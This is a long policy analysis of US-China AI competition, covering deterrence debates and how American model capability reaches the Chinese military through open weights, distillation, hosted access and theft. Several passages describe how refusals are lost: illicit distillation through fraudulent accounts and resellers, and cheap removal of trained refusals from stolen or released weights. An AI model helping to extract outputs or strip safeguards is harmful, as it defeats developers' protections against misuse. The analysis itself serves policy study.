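Iran shows that a powerful state will attack a programme it fears. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do, so the comparison offers little evidence about whether one nuclear power could bomb another's data centres and keep the fighting limited. Most of the case for MAIM therefore depends on covert sabotage and cyberattacks being enough by themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to these methods, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile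 strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable.

Critics also question whether sabotage would deter a state determined to race. Such a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting the project would still require money and time, and that threats aimed specifically at recursion would steer the state towards safer methods. On this sensible but more modest account, MAIM would slow a reckless state and reveal its intentions, but would not guarantee a malfunction.

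### Would leakage steady the balance?

If a commanding lead is the danger, anything that narrows the gap, including theft and copying, might reduce it. In the example above, a follower with a recent copy of the leader's best model might think the leader is less likely to pull away. If this second guess fell from 70 to 60 percent while the others stayed at 70, the combined chance of trampling would drop from 34 to 29 percent, just below the point at which attack makes sense.

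No prominent writer appears to defend this claim in full, and it is best read as an inference from the argument for MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors come closest. They want AI companies to keep their models away from terrorists, but warn that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would raise the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. By that reasoning, some opportunity for theft helps keep the peace.

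Others favour a narrow gap but not leaks. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's recent progress makes collaboration the rational American response. Kreps and colleagues report that Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make a rival prefer peace to attack. The leading country can ask for something in return, such as inspections, when it shares technology openly, but not when a spy takes it.

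There is reason to doubt that leakage would calm the rivalry. A rival most fears a system that a laboratory uses internally to speed up its own research. Distillation and open-weight release only reach models that the developer has made available to outsiders, so neither closes the gap created by such a system. Theft of the newest weights could close it, if the thief had the chips to run them.

Secrecy is a further problem. A successful thief may feel safer, but once the victim finds out, it feels less safe and protects its data centres more heavily, which supporters of MAIM regard as provocative. The victim may also start to fear that its rival will overtake it. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to catch up, so even the intelligence-gathering that MAIM requires could look like an attempt to win.

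Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that fierce competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as systems improve. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, sees more danger in a long period when nobody knows who is ahead, and thinks a faster but more transparent race could be safer. Leakage would add to the competition that worries Brundage because it narrows the gap, and it would leave much of the uncertainty that worries Kreps because it doesn't make the gap easier to measure.

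The idea is plausible in one case, when a follower is about to give up hope, but it is not a good reason for a government to tolerate theft.

### Restraint, and why it is hard to believe

Patell and Guest share Hendrycks's fear but would lower the third guess, about whether the leader would abuse its power. They want the United States to convince other states that it would not trample them even if it could. In the running example, cutting that guess from 70 to 60 percent has the same effect as closing the gap, and the United States could keep building AI as fast as it liked.

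However, a leader bent on conquest would make the same promise to avoid a war until its AI was ready, and would then break it. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise binds such a leader only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from conquest. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would care less what other countries thought of it.

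Proof of good intentions today gives little assurance about the future either, since officials change and people who gain power may come to want different things. A large up-front payment also fails to prove sincerity, because an aggressive state gains more from a period of calm than a peaceful state does, so it would pay too.

One of the more promising proposals is for the leading country to put up a deposit that it would lose if it attacked a rival. The United States could place a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could destroy them. Even this could fail to deter an attack. A country with very advanced AI might become so rich that the loss seemed trivial, or it might seize the chips by force at the same moment as it attacked.

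Patell and Guest also look for ways to make abuse difficult in practice. Developers could train AI systems to refuse any request to undermine another state's sovereignty. Weapons could carry software that lets them fire only after an enemy attack, or that disables them once they cross a border. The border check is easier because it requires only the weapon's location, whereas someone could feed the software false information about whether an attack had taken place. For each of these measures, a rival would want proof that the United States had no secret systems without such limits, and that proof would be very hard to provide. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply remove its trained refusals.

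Other measures need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike and could tighten the reporting rules for covert operations, some of which are now disclosed to only a handful of its members. The Pentagon could promise to use AI-designed weapons only in response to aggression, though Patell and Guest acknowledge that a rival might take such a promise as evidence that the weapons were coming.

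They concede that none of this would be likely to reassure a government that was certain the United States would win and meant it harm. Real governments are less certain, so a partly convincing promise might be enough to keep them from war. The promise would not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up later. This seems the strongest part of their argument, because it depends on shifting a government's estimate by a few points, not on trust.

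Mazarr proposes formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes, along with continued investment to avoid falling behind and a large effort to make society harder to disrupt. He would also disperse, hide and defend data centres so that nobody could hope to win by striking them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient. Protecting data centres in this way is almost the reverse of MAIM, which depends on their staying exposed.

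The disagreement comes largely from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give either country total victory. If he is right, well-protected data centres would calm both sides. If Hendrycks is right that a recursion could put one country far ahead quickly, the same protection would shelter the project its rival most wants to stop.

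### Beijing's position and the American reply

China's government presents itself as a supporter of restraint. In December 2021, it submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations weapons conference, calling on all countries, especially major powers, to develop such systems prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. The paper said that nobody should use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, or use a lead in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty and territorial security. It also called for human control over weapons.

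"Hegemonism" is Beijing's long-standing word for a strong country's domination of weaker ones. In AI, Beijing applies it both to the pursuit of military supremacy and to the use of chips and software to hold other countries back. When Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022, the Chinese foreign ministry accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its hegemony in science and technology. A year later Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. In Beijing's account, then, withholding models and chips is itself a cause of instability.

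This position suits a country that is behind. A rule against absolute advantage would constrain the leader first, and an end to export controls would help the follower catch up. China may still be sincere, since a weaker state has good reason to fear a stronger one, but its statements alone cannot show how it would behave if it were ahead.

Sovereignty is an awkward basis for agreement. Patell and Guest suggest that American AI systems could follow principles the United States has already accepted, and mention the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, in which Washington acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Beijing could therefore argue that an AI system trained to respect Chinese sovereignty should refuse to help defend Taiwan. Any pledge both governments could sign would have to exclude Taiwan, where they are most likely to fight.

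The American reply is that a leader gains nothing by slowing down or sharing. If the United States slows down and China does not, the lead disappears, and Washington might not find out until it is too late. If the United States shares its models, the PLA may get them. The Pentagon's preference for speed and President Trump's refusal to share the American lead both fit this reasoning.

This argument has some force against Beijing's position, because Beijing wants the leading country to give up part of its advantage. It is weaker against Patell and Guest, whose proposals would let the United States keep its lead and limit only how it uses that lead. They defend restraint purely in terms of American interests, arguing that a preventive war would do great damage even to the winner. They also note that Washington sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the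 Cold War.

That history gives both sides some support. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that in the 1940s and 1950s the United States tried to preserve its nuclear advantage by building more weapons. The major agreements to limit them came only after the Soviet Union had largely closed the gap. As the American reply would predict, leaders seldom slow down, but the American advantage did not last either. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that arms control is ready for AI, partly because private companies build it and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so a treaty would require each side to reveal military and commercial secrets to the other.

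### The factual questions that divide the four views

Supporters of denial, absorption, MAIM and restraint want different things partly because they have different priorities. They also disagree about facts:

1. How much American AI capability reaches Chinese military institutions, and how old is it when it arrives? Denial is urgent only if the flow is large and recent, and leakage could reassure Beijing only on the same condition.
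2. How quickly can an armed force turn a better model into fighting power? If it takes many years, a rival has less reason to panic over a new model.
3. Would the benefits of a lead arrive suddenly or gradually, and could they ever threaten a nuclear second strike? MAIM makes most sense if they could be sudden and decisive. If they could not, the remaining danger is that a government wrongly believes they could.
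4. Does AI make a crisis harder to control even when neither side has a commanding lead? If so, neither sabotage nor promises about the lead would remove the risk.
5. Does withholding chips and models slow China down, or does it push China to build its own and convince Beijing that Washington seeks domination?
6. How much can each government find out about the other's AI work? MAIM depends on recognising a dangerous project in time, and an agreement on restraint depends on noticing when someone breaks it.

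## How much American AI capability reaches the Chinese military

American AI capability reaches Chinese military institutions directly when their researchers use an American model, and indirectly when those researchers use a Chinese model trained partly on the outputs of American ones. The direct cases are well documented, but they involve old and mostly small models. Chinese companies have used much newer American models, but analysts disagree about how much this helped them. There is little public evidence of a particular skill passing from an American model through a Chinese company to the PLA.

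### Open-weight models

The best-known direct case is ChatBIT, a chatbot that researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built for intelligence work. They based it on Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights that the American company Meta introduced in February 2023. Cheung (2024) reconstructed the project from Chinese research papers in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

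Adapting such a model takes little computing power. Chinese defence researchers often use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables. If one table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, retraining it means adjusting 25 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead trains two thin tables, one 5,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 5,000, and adds their product to the original. Together they contain 80,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many. The model keeps its general skills and picks up military vocabulary, but this method requires access to the weights.

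The academy's researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on two scores that measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. ChatBIT also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. This is modest evidence because Vicuna was a general chatbot of the same size. The result shows that the military training worked, but it doesn't show that an intelligence officer would gain much from ChatBIT. The researchers considered ChatBIT ready for operational use, and The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) described the PLA as already deploying a version of Llama, but Cheung documents only tests and demonstrations.

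Defence companies have used Llama too. Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming. The language model chose the overall settings, and a second program adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. Reward scores in the simulation rose by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the state arms maker NORINCO explored using the same model to control simulated troops in exercises.

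Meta's licence forbade military use. The company said the PLA had broken the terms, but it could not enforce them once the weights were public.

In 2024 The Diplomat saw the PLA's choice of Llama over Chinese models as a sign that China believed it was far behind. The PLA now has less reason to choose an American model. By July 2026 the largest open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Some capability also flows from China to the US. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that the American chipmaker Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models.

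### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make AI cheaper to run. Quanta Magazine traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers. Engineers at the time often ran many models together to get better results, and the researchers proposed training one smaller model, the student, to reproduce what the larger system, the teacher, had learned.

The 2015 method used the teacher model's probabilities as well as its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The vehicle behind the shed is a", a teacher might assign 70 percent to "truck", 20 percent to "tank" and 9 percent to "tractor", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. Training adjusts the student model's weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's, so the student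 learns which wrong answers are nearly right as well as which answer is best.

A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally gets only the text, in this case the word "truck". If he asked a hundred times and counted the answers, his estimate of the 20 percent probability for "tank" would still be uncertain by about four points either way, and it would cover only one word of one sentence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore says in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that the original technique is impossible with closed models. Most of what people now call distillation is producing synthetic training data. Toner (2026) drew the same distinction in testimony to the US Senate.

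Text is still valuable. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses for it. A developer can train a student on the teacher's finished answers, or on its chain of thought, the step-by-step working a model writes before answering. The teacher can also clean up data the developer already has, or grade the student's work during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns rewards for solving them. Reasoning is expensive to develop, which makes the chain of thought especially sought after, and many American companies therefore hide it from users.

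Reinforcement learning also limits how much computing a developer can save by copying another model. The student model has to generate its own attempts at each problem, which takes most of the computing, and Lambert notes that another model's attempts cannot replace them.

How much of a teacher model's ability a student model keeps depends partly on the student's size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with students trained on its outputs. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 percent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 percent. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the large student 62.1 percent and the small one 33.8 percent. A small student can thus keep a narrow skill while losing much of the teacher's breadth. This matters for drones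 and other equipment that can carry only small models. R1's reasoning was also fully visible, so an outsider copying a closed model would probably do worse.

Students sometimes outperform their teachers, though, and *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a technical study, reports cases of this. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, as a counter-example. Developers add their own data and training after distillation, so one cannot tell from a strong result how much came from the teacher.

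A student may also lose the teacher's refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep safeguards such as those against helping with biological weapons. A test by the San Francisco company CTGT suggests that censorship can be lost in the same way. CTGT trained a student on a DeepSeek model's outputs to improve the student's financial reasoning. DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the student said there was, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A military that copied only a model's coding skill might likewise get a model that rarely refused to write a cyberattack.

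### What military researchers have distilled

In July 2026 Reuters published a review, carried by Military Times, of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. It included over 60 papers analysed by Cheung, who published his own study the same month. Both describe military researchers learning from American models, but they also include work to which no American model is known to have contributed.

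The clearest case involving an American model is that of PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers wanted software to summarise computer code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that it could run entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that they found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters describes the unit as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that service's unit numbers begin with 96.

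Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a text-classification program, which they proposed using to monitor and moderate social media. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They asked OpenAI's InstructGPT for eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and trained a model on the results.

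The examples closest to combat are not evidence of a leak. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone, analyse video and help with navigation and targeting after the drone lost contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences put a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters names no American teacher model for either project. Any armed force can shrink its own model by the same method, so these papers show Chinese skill with a standard technique.

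Some of Cheung's evidence that researchers conceal their copying needs similar care. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as work on making distillation harder to detect, but its title refers to backdoor attacks in federated learning, in which one of several parties training a shared model secretly tampers with it. Hiding such tampering is a different problem from hiding that a Chinese model learned from an American one.

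The cases with a named American model, including those that used open weights, are:

| Chinese institution | American model | Model introduced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2022 | Summarising code |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 2022 | Step-by-step reasoning |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 2024 | Sorting social media text |
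| Academy of Military Sciences | Llama-13B (Meta) | 2023 | Intelligence questions (ChatBIT) |
| Aviation Industry Corporation of China | Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | Simulated radar jamming |
| NORINCO | Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | Simulated forces |

All of these models were far behind the frontier by 2026. Cheung estimates that papers appear one to two years after the research, so he treats them as a minimum estimate of what the PLA can do. He is right that secret work would not appear in journals, but the delay doesn't fully explain the choice of models. GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as OpenAI's best model in March 2023, and Haiku was the smallest and cheapest of the three Claude 3 models when Anthropic released it. The researchers seem to have picked models that were cheap and good enough for a narrow job. If so, denying them the newest American model would not have stopped these projects.

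### What Chinese companies have distilled

Chinese AI companies have used newer American models on a far larger scale. The PLA has requested models from some of those companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in its tenders. McFaul and Bresnick also mention reports of distillation as another way American technology reaches the PLA, though they did not investigate it.

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In February 2026 it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that Anthropic, in a letter to senators dated 10 June, attributed another 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with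 Alibaba.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that MiniMax's activity matched the company's published product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusations credible, but outsiders have not seen the records. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the total at more than 44.8 million exchanges, but treats the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

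The volume is large by the standards of AI training. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which makes the February total 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good answers. Alibaba's exchanges would add several hundred billion more if they were about as long.

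DeepSeek's share is only 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens by the same calculation. Lambert expects this to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He may slightly underestimate it, since Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion well-chosen tokens were enough to distil R1. Still, Anthropic's records are little evidence that DeepSeek, whose models the Chinese military has adopted, owes its abilities to Claude. The records don't cover what DeepSeek took from other developers. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

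#### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They called this practice, known as distillation, the core of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of getting the data.

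All six are civilian companies, so the accusation concerns only the first stage of the indirect route, from an American developer to a Chinese one. Evidence that the PLA uses what these companies build has to come from other sources.

Parts of the advisory do not fit the known dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Three of the listed models, Claude 3.7 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), came out too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1, and the last two also came out after the period the agencies give.

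The agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families. DeepSeek issued an updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name for new versions until the end of that year. On this more charitable reading, DeepSeek could have used most of the listed models for the later versions, though "mid-2025" would still be wrong. The list would also not explain the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington.

The list also has smaller oddities. It includes "GPT-4 Nano", presumably a mistake for GPT-4.1 Nano. The agencies count GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI published it as an open-weight model under a permissive licence, so learning from it is borrowing rather than a leak. Errors like these make the advisory unreliable on which models were distilled from which. They weaken the claim that large campaigns took place less, because the American companies have made similar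 accusations from their own records.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the timing makes this unlikely. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the start of restrictions on Fable 5 to 12 June, about five weeks before K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 outputs late in training, but it would have had little time to build a model around them. The company had already denied similar allegations in July and credited K3 to its own innovations.

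#### The November 2026 review and the Chinese response

In November Reuters published a second review, covering more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported.

Its examples are mostly civilian. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, scored and improved the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers because they pay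 for one expensive query and can then reuse the answer many times.

Several of the named American models were again old. A project by the university and the food-delivery company Meituan, published in February 2026, used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The advisory describes much newer models. By mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. If this is accurate, American capabilities can reach a Chinese company within months, although the military papers involve models that are years old.

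Chinese officials do not deny that distillation happens. When American officials raised it in Chengdu in July, their counterparts called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete promises. China also says that American companies do the same, and there is some truth in this. Interconnects quotes Elon Musk answering "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. The American complaint is stronger against false accounts and attempts to extract hidden reasoning than against distillation itself.

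#### How much the companies gained

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS leans towards the American view. It argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it helped them. It adds that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is underdeveloped, so developers may be getting that data from American models instead. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), however, accepts that frontier outputs give a model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress or that losing them would do great harm. Lambert agrees that they help most when a developer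 enters a new field, and expects them to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

Distillation can help a developer without being decisive. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it could let a developer approach broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, and need far less still for a narrow skill, but doubts that this would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Epoch AI bases the estimate on a few published models and calls the evidence patchy, but the estimate is more informative than counts of exchanges, which measure effort rather than benefit. Cheung, who is alarmed by the practice, also says that its role in Chinese AI is not decisive. The public evidence does not support the official's stronger claim.

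Two popular forms of evidence prove less than they seem to. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to call itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. This suggests that the training data included outputs from American models, but a developer can pick those up from the many chatbot conversations posted online, without running a campaign to collect them. Rising test scores are no better as evidence, because Chinese engineers could have achieved them by other means.

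### Hosted access through intermediaries

Chinese users can also use an American model without training one or obtaining a copy. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Chinese state hackers have also used Claude in their operations.

Customers in China use American models through resellers that hide where a request comes from. A reseller may hold many accounts and mix different customers' requests, making it hard for the developer to tell who is asking. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to American models, and their privacy promises may prevent them from sharing what they see with the developer. CNAS concludes that each company can see only a fragment of the traffic.

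SCSP points out that people who use an intermediary to reach American models are not necessarily distilling them. Using one is even weaker evidence that someone is a military user, because Chinese students and programmers want these models too. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the traffic comes from military users.

Hosted access has a serious drawback for the PLA because an officer who asks about a secret weapon reveals it to the Americans. The researchers at Unit 96941 trained their own model for this reason. The developer might also cut off access during a war. Hosted models are more useful for unclassified work in peacetime, such as translating foreign documents or writing ordinary code. They give the user a much better model than training a small student model would, and they are available as soon as a reseller offers them.

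### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would remove most of the limits on the other routes. The thief could inspect the model's full output probabilities, retrain it on military data and, with enough chips, run it on a closed network.

There appears to be no publicly known case of China stealing a frontier model's weights. The American companies' complaints against Chinese developers are about model outputs, and CNAS discusses weight theft mainly to explain the appeal of distillation, which lets the copier avoid the insider-threat programmes and network defences that protect the weights. Weights of less advanced models have leaked, as in March 2023, when someone posted Meta's first Llama models online after the company had offered them to approved researchers.

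The prosecuted cases concern know-how. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with technology companies in China. Files like these could help a company build a better computing cluster.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a successful thief would keep quiet and a company that discovered the loss might do the same. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing employees to compromising the hardware supply. It sets out five levels of security and concludes that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. Since China is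 one of those states, it is reasonable to treat theft as possible, but no one can quantify the risk from public information.

### What would settle the amount

To measure the indirect flow, an analyst would need to know how much outputs from American models improved a Chinese model and whether the PLA uses that model.

The most direct way to measure how much distillation helps a Chinese model is to train the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the results. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this because the Chinese developer holds the starting model and its private training data, while the records of what it extracted are scattered among American companies. A full-scale run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding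 than on abstract puzzles, and distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to use scarce chips for commercially useful skills.

Smaller experiments are feasible. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* proposes distilling different models into newly trained ones to see whether the new models acquire the general abilities in question. American developers could make such a test more realistic by giving independent researchers a sample of the suspicious exchanges. The researchers could train an open-weight Chinese model on the sample and measure how much it improves at military-relevant tasks, such as finding software flaws. The results could show whether tens of millions of exchanges are likely to provide a few weeks of progress or a year's, although the experiment would not reproduce a frontier training run.

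The second question requires different records. A tender for "DeepSeek" shows what a military unit wanted to buy, but not whether the supplier delivered it, which version the unit received, or whether anyone used it. Contract completions, version numbers and accounts from users would be better evidence, and model names in future military papers would also help. If papers published in 2027 and 2028 describe work with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, PLA researchers were directly using newer American models in 2025 and 2026 than the present record suggests. If the papers still describe GPT-3.5, or describe Chinese teacher models instead, American models matter less to PLA researchers than news coverage suggests.

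## Whether better models make stronger forces

A model affects a battle only through a series of steps, and any of them can fail. Take software that recognises warships in satellite images:

1. The navy obtains the model and installs it on computers cleared for secret material.
2. Engineers connect it to a steady supply of fresh images.
3. The model identifies the ship correctly, even through haze or after the crew has disguised it.
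4. An officer believes the result and orders an attack.
5. A missile arrives before the ship has moved away.
6. Losing the ship weakens the enemy enough to matter.

A military with access to a better model no longer has to build one, and may identify targets more accurately. The other steps depend on absorbing the model into the force, which takes networks, data, training, trust and weapons. Tasks vary greatly in how much of this they require. A drone may have to get from image to attack in seconds, with all of these working at once. A program that breaks into a computer network needs few of them, because the code it writes is already the weapon.

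### Intelligence and command

The PLA publishes many of its purchasing notices, and these are the best public evidence of how it wants to use AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some units wanted software to translate Ukrainian documents or pick out leaders' voices in recordings. Others wanted to forecast unrest from news and social media, or to merge data from satellites, radars and drones into one picture. One request described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

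The PLA's leaders doubt their officers' judgment, which gives the PLA its own reason to want software that advises commanders. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA hopes AI will make up for officers' poor judgment. But an officer who makes bad decisions alone is also less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 contract awards from the same two years. State-owned companies' contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with about $170,000 for firms that report no state ownership. But those firms made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts. The most successful state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, makes military radars and command systems and won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, a speech and translation specialist, led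 the firms that report no state ownership, with 20.

The 2,090 awards with a stated price total only $535.5 million over two years, or roughly $256,000 each. The annual total is less than a thousandth of Chinese military spending. Many requests set a deadline of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The PLA seems to be trying many cheap ideas and expecting some to fail, which may be a sensible way to learn. But secret programmes do not appear on a public website, so these totals are a poor guide to the PLA's overall spending on AI.

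#### DeepSeek in the PLA

The PLA came to favour DeepSeek's models soon after the company released R1 in January 2025. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld found a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating the use of DeepSeek, and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices calling for DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private firms won most of the resulting contracts.

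The intended uses vary widely. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

By 2026 the PLA was seeking models from more companies. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an investigation by two US House committees, which found a January request for servers that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system. A notice in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, and required all four to work on an internal network with no internet connection. Another asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. With this much choice, the PLA does not depend on any single company and can switch when one publishes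 a better model.

#### What a tender proves

A procurement request shows that a unit has a need and some money, and a contract award shows that a company has promised to deliver something. Neither contains test results, and Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how well the systems perform. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built.

Performance claims in Chinese research papers need checking too. According to BusinessWorld, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to plan a battle, so the system was probably doing something much simpler than what planners do. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that organisations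 that develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

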